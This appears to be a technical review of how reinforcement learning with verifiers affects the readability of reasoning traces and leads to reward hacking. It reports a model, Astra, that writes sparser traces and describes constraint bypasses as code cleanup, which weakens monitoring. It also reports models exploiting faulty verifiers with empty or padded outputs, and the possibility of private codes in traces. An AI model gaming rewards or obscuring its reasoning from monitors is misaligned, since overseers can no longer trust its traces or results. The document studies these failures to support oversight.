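Critics were more worried about what would come next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could simply increase the number of loops later. The published research gives some reason to doubt that this would help much. A 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with an average of 32 loops could use 64, but the largest looped model in that research, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026)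 reports that several experts told Fortune they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that traces were one of the few ways investigators could piece together how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that July.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. With reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than earlier models, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. A monitor reading only the traces found less evidence of misbehaviour, mostly because there was less to read. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote longer traces.

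Some of the wording had also become vaguer. When a coding task was impossible under the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. A test for gibberish would not detect this change because the sentences are still readable.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from recurrent depth. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces. That control rose during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to work without traces. The architecture could still have affected how much Astra writes. But Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. This could happen because any model that gets better at solving problems without notes needs fewer of them, and a reward for the answer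 alone does nothing to preserve the notes it no longer needs.

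## What it costs to keep traces readable

Sullivan and Koller argue that training models to keep their traces readable would reduce performance. Under their third theorem, any limit on language drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that making the traces of frontier models easier to monitor necessarily makes the models worse.

### The theorem

The theorem has four main premises:

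1. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.
2. The answer key isn't random, so each question has a best answer.
3. Humans have some chance, however tiny, of writing any combination of trace and answer, including wrong answers.
4. Language drift is the KL divergence from human language to the model, taken over traces and answers together.

Now consider a perfect model, which always gives the best answer. It gives wrong answers a probability of zero, but humans sometimes give them, so its language drift is infinite. Any finite limit therefore rules it out. Take the best model within some limit ε and mix in a little of the perfect model. The mixture earns more reward, and since the original was already the best model allowed, the mixture must lie outside the limit. So for every limit ε there is a looser limit δ with

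$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi)$$

where *R* is the expected reward.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on how the trace is worded and would hold even if every trace were one token long. The limit binds because humans get questions wrong that a good model answers correctly.

The theorem also gives no rate. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that some tasks probably need very little drift, and they ran no experiment on this theorem. For a single question with a reliable answer key, though, the rate is easy to work out. Suppose humans answer correctly with probability *h*, and a model does so with a higher probability *a*. The least drift the model can have is

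$$h\log\frac{h}{a} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-a}$$

A model reaches this minimum by writing correct responses exactly as humans write them, only more often.

| Model's accuracy | Least drift if humans are right 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.51 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 1.61 | 3.82 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 |

In the middle column, raising the limit from 2 to 5 improves the best possible accuracy by less than half a percentage point. None of this drift makes the traces harder to read.

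Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that most human traces on a very hard task lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept writing those traces and then gave correct answers would have changed what the traces mean. This is true, but the model could instead write correct traces more often. Their measure counts this as drift, although a reader would presumably welcome it.

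Requiring readable traces could still reduce the reward a model achieves. It can't raise the best possible reward, and it lowers that maximum if the model can solve some questions only through reasoning that nobody can follow. Even where readable solutions exist, they might be harder to find in training. The theorem doesn't establish whether either problem occurs, so this has to be tested experimentally.

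### Cold-start data

DeepSeek tried to make R1 readable from the beginning with its cold-start data, a few thousand example traces. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company made them:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of reasoning questions.
2. Filters kept traces with correct answers and a readable format, and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style.
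4. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, using the human versions as examples.
5. People checked the results.

DeepSeek chose a first-person style for R1's reasoning because it found that users preferred it. R1 therefore tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

After the cold start, training continued with reinforcement learning that used the language consistency reward, then a second round of fine-tuning that included non-reasoning data, and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

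| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and the cold-start model none, so the cold-start model's lower maths scores don't show that making traces readable hurts performance. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples had already raised its AIME score well above the base model's 15.6%.

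The final R1 is well ahead of R1-Zero in coding and slightly ahead on AIME, but 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad and 4 behind in science. The more human style of R1's traces could explain some of those losses. DeepSeek itself suggests that human habits of reasoning may limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw traces. But R1 also had different training data, extra rewards and more stages of training, any of which could have raised or lowered the scores. It's also unclear how much readability DeepSeek gained, since the AI judge in Jose's study rated R1's traces only slightly more legible than R1-Zero's.

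A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the supervised data. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) took eight puzzle tasks on which reinforcement learning alone had left a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with nearly useless traces. They first fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

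The researchers removed any statement of the answer from each trace and had GPT-4o-mini answer from what remained, once with the question and once without it. A trace counted as sufficient if the two answers matched. Without fine-tuning, fewer than 10% of traces were sufficient by the end of training, and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With fine-tuning on 64 examples, about 65% were sufficient, and with 512, about 75%. Accuracy also rose, reaching between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

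Clearer traces came with better performance, but the examples also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, which probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on equally correct but badly written explanations would show how much the clarity contributed.

### Rewarding traces that others can follow

Another approach is to add readability to the reward. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training only for correct answers could make solutions to school maths problems less legible. They then trained small verifier models to judge solutions, a "helpful" model to produce correct solutions that the verifiers would accept, and a "sneaky" model to produce wrong solutions that the verifiers would accept. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions.

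The model in that work reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid this "legibility tax" with two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. In their test, the solver scored 57.0%, the translator 56.9%, and a single model trained for both goals 22.3%. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

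A translator doesn't make the original trace any more readable. It keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but nothing requires its explanation to match how the solver reached that answer. The explanation could help someone check a proof, but it's much less useful for finding out what a model was trying to do.

REMUL, introduced in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), rewards a model for writing traces that other models can follow. The researchers cut each trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gave the truncated traces to three other models, the listeners, which each continued the reasoning to an answer. The trained model earned a point whenever a listener reached the same answer it had, right or wrong. A separate round of supervised fine-tuning on the final answers then restored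 accuracy.

These are averages over four reasoning benchmarks. An AI judge rated legibility, apparently out of 100, and only for Qwen3.

| Training | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Phi-4 accuracy | Qwen3-14B legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
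| REMUL | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Training on correctness alone gave the least legible traces, 2.1 points below the starting model's. Rewarding only agreement with the listeners gave the most legible traces but reduced accuracy, perhaps because a model can easily get listeners to agree by giving the answer they would have guessed anyway. REMUL improved on the starting model in both legibility and accuracy.

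Averaged over four benchmarks, REMUL was less accurate than correctness training by 1.0 point on Qwen3 and 1.6 points on Phi-4. Three of the benchmarks have 250 questions or fewer, so those averages are noisy. On the fourth, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, the gaps were 2.6 and 1.7 points, so REMUL probably reduces accuracy slightly. But some of the loss may come from its fine-tuning step, which could be a weaker way to teach correctness than reinforcement learning.

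The result in the fourth row, which Sivakumaran and colleagues take as evidence that the two rewards conflict, may instead come from how the rewards are weighted. In the formula as printed, agreement is worth up to 9 points (three listeners at three cut-offs) and correctness only 3. A wrong answer that every listener reproduces at every cut-off therefore scores 9, more than the 8 given to a correct answer reproduced five times.

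Yu and colleagues had more success when they added their sufficiency test to the ordinary correctness reward, with equal weight. Traces became more sufficient while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could pass this test by copying the question into its trace, so they also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the scores still improved. On tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, the extra reward didn't reliably raise accuracy, but it did encourage traces with checkable steps.

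### Training with a weaker partner

Tandem training needs no score for readability. Two models take turns writing a single response, and only the stronger one learns from the result. If the stronger model writes something its partner can't continue, the response tends to fail. West, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), using a model that had learned a special notation for arithmetic and a partner that didn't use it. The stronger model's use of the notation fell from 99% of its solutions to none within 20 updates, and its accuracy stayed above its partner's.

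Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to competition maths in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The partner was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and a coin flip at each word decided which model wrote next. They compared this with GRPO, with and without a KL penalty towards the same frozen copy. Accuracy here is the chance that the trained model, working alone, gets at least one of four attempts right. Surprise is how poorly the frozen copy predicts each token of the trace.

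| Training | Accuracy | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The strong KL penalty made traces more predictable but lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Tandem training achieved most of that gain in predictability and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of about 2 points. When the trained model and the frozen copy alternated reasoning steps, the pair kept 99.8% of the tandem model's solo accuracy, compared with 94.3% for the GRPO model.

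This is the best evidence here that traces can be made more readable with almost no trade-off. It is limited because a trace that is predictable to the starting model may not be clear to a person. Tandem training also didn't make traces more predictable to the frozen copy on AIME, the benchmark where both models' traces were least predictable to it. If the trade-off becomes large only on the hardest problems, a test with a 4-billion-parameter model might miss it.

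The studies' results also can't be averaged into a single figure, because they measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues note that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. An AI judge might rate such a trace as clear even though a weaker model couldn't continue it.

### The risk of scoring traces

Even if keeping traces readable doesn't reduce accuracy, rewarding readability could make them less trustworthy. Suppose a developer adds a score for clear reasoning to the reward. A model can raise that score by reasoning more clearly, or by writing clear-looking text while the computation that determines the answer happens elsewhere, in the network's layers or in wording whose real role the scorer doesn't detect. Both can receive the same reward, so training can reinforce either.

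Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warn in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding traces for being short, following a certain style or avoiding offensive content may make them less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions.

The danger should depend on how much the model needs its trace. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it could do without but tends to write it out anyway. On tasks that require written reasoning, the model can't fill the whole trace with irrelevant text, though it might still leave out the parts that reveal misbehavior. On the others, it can write almost anything. Many of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues studied didn't require written reasoning. Where traces ended up with very low scores, models trained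 to answer directly did about as well.

The REMUL experiments include a small example of a score improving without the quality it was meant to measure. The researchers trained one model directly to admit when a hint had changed its answer. Its admissions became much more frequent, but on other tests its answers depended less on its reasoning than before training, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 points.

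Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't remove all the training pressure on it, since the same weights produce the trace and the answer. Human raters who see traces may be influenced by them, and a reward model trained on their ratings can carry that preference into training. Korbak and colleagues think, however, that supervising traces might teach models to reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less informative traces for a large gain in safety.

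Anwar and colleagues try to improve traces without a grader that the model could learn to exploit. Their reward measures how much more likely an output is after its own trace than after an average trace for the same question. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.3 on average, the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, before dividing by the output's length. A trace that gives no information about the output gets a reward of zero.

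On GPT-OSS-120B, after the length penalty had made its traces less complete, this recovered 56% of the lost quality on GPQA while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME it recovered only 24% of the lost quality. Task performance held steady or improved on AIME and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code in which odd phrases reliably predict its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to hide its reasoning selectively.

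## Errors in verifiers and how training exploits them

Verifiers often misjudge responses, although the case for using them assumes that they judge correctly. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 40 correct responses and 60 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 36 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones. Its false negative rate is 4/40, or 10%, and its false positive rate is 3/60, or 5%. Its recall, the share of correct responses that it accepts, is 36/40, or 90%. Its precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, is 36/39, or 92%.

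Whether a response counts as wrong depends on what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. By that standard, the confused GSM8K traces from Llama and Gemma that happened to end in the right number were false positives.

### Errors by type of verifier

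Rule-based verifiers compare a final answer with a stored one, and they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. If the stored answer is "3 hours", a verifier may reject "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule-based maths verifiers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets. Recall was also lower for more capable models, because they solve problems whose answers are harder to match. In an audit described in *Checking the Checkers*, common maths verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers, depending on which of four configurations was used.

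Test suites for code tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few tests can't catch every bug. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from an untrained model and found that about 15% of those that passed the original tests failed a much larger set.

Model-based judges can recognise equivalent answers that rule-based verifiers miss, but they accept wrong answers more often. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones, while a rule-based verifier in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers may write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and have a judge mark which ones a response meets. The rubric may leave out something important,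 which adds a second source of error.

These are tendencies, since a carelessly written program can be as easy to fool as a judge. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty checkers for maths, code and tool use. Simple search procedures soon found wrong responses that earned full reward, without training a language model.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the verifier in the first example makes its mistakes at random. Correct responses then earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so the gap between them is 0.85 instead of 1. In general the gap is

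$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

As long as *J* is positive, training still favours correct responses, but more slowly. The model can't learn to exploit the errors, because the verifier is equally likely to reward any wrong response. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong responses.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by occasionally reversing the verdicts for a whole group of responses. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 0, 0, 1 and 1, which reverses the sign of every GRPO advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size and keeps its sign.

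Qwen3-8B, trained on MBPP, scored within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%, but did much worse at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Noise in individual responses lowered scores more than noise in whole groups. Reversing 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though with only two runs.

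The paper's title is broader than this experiment supports. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model was given a question, so no wrong program earned a reward reliably, and they state that the experiment doesn't model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kind of errors they made.

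### How a rare error takes over

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a particular phrase. A model can then learn to produce responses with that property.

In a hypothetical training set, half the questions are easy for the model and half are very hard. On every question, 1% of the model's responses are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier rejects all other wrong answers. With a very weak KL penalty, the ideal policy drops the rejected responses and keeps the relative probabilities of the accepted ones unchanged.

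| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, before training | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Easy questions, after | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Hard questions, before | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard questions, after | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| All questions, before | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| All questions, after | 54% | 46% | 0% |

The verifier's false positive rate was 1.3% at the start, but by the end nearly half of all responses were incorrect and accepted anyway. The run might look like a success because the reward was perfect and accuracy had doubled.

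Nearly all of the growth comes from the hard questions, where the flaw is ten times as common as a correct answer. A group of 16 responses to a hard question has a 15% chance of containing at least one accepted error and a 1.6% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If only one response in the group is rewarded, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, whether or not it is correct.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced several outcomes of this kind by planting errors in a perfect verifier for decimal sums. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally, with some delay. When it accepted answers that were only close, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled.

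*Checking the Checkers* also tested a verifier that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64% with a polite opening word, compared with 86% for a perfect verifier, and fell to 0.6% with a word associated with programming. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start of training and how much advantage the word brought. When a word earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

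### A better verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues tried to improve on exact rules with a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for this task. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

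They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against each version. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the model's responses to 1,000 training questions. They treated these judgements, which agreed closely with human ones in a separate check, as ground truth and did not use them in training.

| Verifier | Best average accuracy, six maths benchmarks | Training reward compared with the oracle |
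|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | Stayed close |
| Rules and untrained model | 57.3% | Stayed close |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 55.6% | Diverged after about 450 iterations |

After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, but the oracle reward did not. The oracle reward later fell steeply and accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce answers with almost no content, or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. GPT-4o, the oracle, might also accept such text, but that would make the measured gap between the two rewards too small.

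This is strong evidence that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't predict how well a verifier will work in training. The fixed test contained genuine attempts to solve the problem, whereas training pushes the model toward whatever the verifier accepts.

Training did not exploit the exact rules, but their false negatives probably lowered accuracy somewhat, since the untrained hybrid did 2.3 points better. That hybrid may also be exploitable. When Huang and colleagues tested its language model with deliberately bad answers, it accepted more than a fifth of the answers of several kinds. They suspect that the policy did not exploit this during training because it was too weak to discover such answers.

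Another fine-tuned verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without reasoning first. It accepted about 1% or less of each kind of bad answer, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning. This is plausible, though xVerify was also trained differently.

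Other judges have failed more suddenly. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on MATH in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which took over within about 170 steps. In another experiment, 94% of outputs became the same short opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Fine-tuning the judge to reject known exploits prevented the collapses in the first experiment, but a further search still found new exploits that sometimes worked.

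### Rubrics

With rubrics, the errors are often less obvious. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 iterations, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that three frontier models all rejected.

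| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge mistakenly credited responses that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or were only roughly on topic. The proportions of these errors hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have caused more of the same errors rather than new kinds. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, performance under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined.

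Using a strong judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. The trained model's responses were more complete by the rubric's standards but less accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the criteria behind these gains, which mostly concerned whether a response included something, were associated with longer responses containing more claims. A rubric can thus encourage longer responses, much as a learned reward model can, even when the judge applies it correctly.

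### Are accepted errors inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about whether training inherits accepted errors from the base model or amplifies them. Both descriptions can fit the same run, as the worked example shows. On each question, the odds of an accepted error against a correct answer never changed, so the errors were inherited. Over all questions, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong rose from about 4% to 46%, which looks like amplification. To tell the two apart, a study has to compare responses to the same question.

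Zhang's July 2026 study is the best evidence for inheritance. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems, with five random seeds each. The reward was based on the original tests for one version and on a set averaging about 105 tests per problem for the other. Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

After 400 steps, the version trained with more tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on held-out problems, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The original tests had given 8.4 points more reward during training, with almost no effect on ability. About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed the larger set of tests, both early and late in training. An audit found that roughly half of these programs were wrong and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests.

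Zhang also looked for the same errors in untrained models. Among the untrained models' programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, 9 of 11 recurring wrong outputs were at least as common as after training. Results on the main measures were similar for two other model families, and Zhang found no growth in accepted errors when training continued to 800 steps.

Several kinds of experiment provide evidence of amplification. *Checking the Checkers* reports work by Helff and colleagues on puzzles that ask for a general rule. The checker was an exact program, but it tested only whether the response labelled the given examples correctly. One model learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule on up to 74% of hard puzzles, and the reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, two of six models collapsed into reward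 hacking after fine-tuning on traces, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Without that fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors gain on correct responses. Let *s*<sub>G</sub>, *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>N</sub> be the changes in the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, and let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Under idealised training, *q* grows if

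$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely. The second is never negative and increases with *q*, so the more often the model makes accepted errors, the more training can reinforce them.

In the language-model experiment, the task was to rewrite a string of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected errors. If training had only removed the rejected responses, about half of the rest should have been correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up strongly favoured hacking because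 copying the hint was much easier than doing the task, but training still did much more than preserve the initial balance between correct responses and accepted errors.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the verifier's rewards alone, because the training record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. When they checked a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust training, accuracy reached 95.2%.

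*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) may explain why the studies disagree. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. At the start of training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses, averaged over questions. By the end, that share had fallen to 2.5% when every question had a different accepted wrong answer, but had risen to 16.0% when all the questions had the same one.

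The rise to 16.0% is within the margin of error. But with a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points when the error worked on every question, and still fell when it worked on one. Giving each question its own copy of the model removed the pattern, which suggests that the shared weights cause it. When the verifier rewards a wrong answer on one question, the update makes that answer more likely on other questions too, while updates from questions where the verifier rejects it make it less likely.

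Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how many problems an error works on. The errors in Zhang's study were specific to individual problems, while the hack in Khalifa and colleagues' study works on every problem. This is the most convincing explanation so far, although Li and colleagues haven't tested it on a real language model, and Zhang found that accepted errors held steady rather than shrinking. Zhang's result shows that gaps in an ordinary test suite may do little harm to small models in a short run, but it doesn't extend to flaws that work on every problem, which experiments suggest are unsafe.

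### What happened to the traces

Most of these experiments measured rewards and answers, and in some the model could not write a trace. Li and colleagues' model, for instance, wrote only two-digit answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring traces, because it studied written explanations. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. The policies were small programs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which reasons mattered in each case.

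One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision, so adding irrelevant ones cost nothing. In the first of two runs, its reward reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. These are the changes during training in both runs:

| Reward | Final true score | Reasons cited | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, run 1 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 |
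| Exact, run 2 | 0.905 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 67 → 50 |
| Sufficiency only, run 1 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 |
| Sufficiency only, run 2 | 0.639 | 5.1 → 8.6 | 68 → 58 |

The explanations became shorter under both rewards, so a word count would not have revealed the padding. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings. In all ten repeats, the model trained on the faulty reward ended with a lower true score than the one trained on the exact reward, but the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.2 originally. These explanations were scored, so the result may not carry over to a trace that the verifier does not score.

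Egashira and colleagues compared sample responses from their arithmetic runs. When the opening word was the polite one, the working after it was still mostly correct. When it was the programming word, the model wrote what looked like code, made up the code's output and copied an arbitrary number from it as the answer. It had adopted a whole style of working that matched the word but was useless for the task. These are individual examples, so they don't show how much the traces changed on average.

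False negatives can change a model's language too. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A real maths verifier is unlikely to reject English outright, but one that fails to recognise a language's number formats or units would also push the model away from that language, though more weakly.

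## Do verifier-based rewards prevent drift or move it?

A better verifier would prevent the failures that come from accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Some researchers also argue that an accurate verifier makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Liu and colleagues, who identified GRPO's length bias, set the penalty's coefficient β to zero for this reason. They point out that the penalty keeps the policy close to responses that a learned reward model can score accurately, which isn't needed with a rule-based verifier. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses, and they thought it might improve performance.

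DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding neural reward models, reward hacking and the cost of retraining, point the same way, although R1-Zero's training kept a small penalty. Written out in full, the safeguard argument runs:

1. A learned reward model causes drift because it is accurate only for responses like those it learned from.
2. A verifier is accurate for any response the policy might write.
3. Drift comes only from errors in the reward.
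4. So training with a verifier causes no drift, and developers can drop the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues claim only that verifiers remove the worry about inaccurate rewards. Concluding that verifiers also prevent drift in the traces requires assuming that drift has no other source.

Some researchers dropped the KL penalty because they trusted the verifier. *DAPO* omits it for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so there is no need to hold it back.

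### Where the rewards are accurate

A learned reward model can cause drift even before the policy produces unfamiliar answers. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models strongly favored length when scoring ordinary answers. A reward model that accurately predicts what people like can also make answers longer, if people like long answers.

The premise about verifiers is nearly true for maths problems with a short numerical answer, but much weaker for small test suites, AI judges and rubrics. A program applies the same rule to every response, so its errors don't multiply as the policy moves away from its starting point, but training can still move the policy towards responses that the program scores wrongly. To test the rest of the argument on the best case, suppose that the verifier never makes a mistake.

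### A perfect verifier that checks only the answer

Take a policy π that reasons in clear English, and a code *f* that turns each trace into a different one. The code might swap the words "therefore" and "overshadow" wherever they appear. Now imagine a second policy π′ that writes *f*(*z*) whenever π would have written *z*, and then gives the same answer:

$$\pi'(f(z), y \mid x) = \pi(z, y \mid x)$$

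Summing both sides over all traces gives π′(*y* | *x*) = π(*y* | *x*), so the two policies have the same accuracy and expected reward on every question. This holds even if the code replaces every word in the vocabulary with another, making the trace unreadable without the key. The reward therefore doesn't favor English over any of these codes, even though the verifier makes no errors.

The thought experiment shows that the reward permits a code, not that training would produce one. The model would have to learn to use the code, and nothing rewards it for doing so. Sullivan and Koller also distinguish between permitting drift and causing it. An ideal training run would leave the relative probabilities of correct traces unchanged.

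However, traces in real runs also change when the rewards are essentially correct, so errors in the reward are not the only cause of drift. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English on school maths problems, whose numerical answers are easy to check, though the switch may have helped. Responses to the four unsolvable problems also grew longer, even though the extra length didn't help and the verifier correctly rejected every response.

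A defender of verifier-based rewards could reply that ignoring the trace is an error in the reward. But an answer-only verifier would then be inaccurate for every response with a badly written trace, so the defender can keep one premise only by giving up another, that the verifier is accurate.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with correctness

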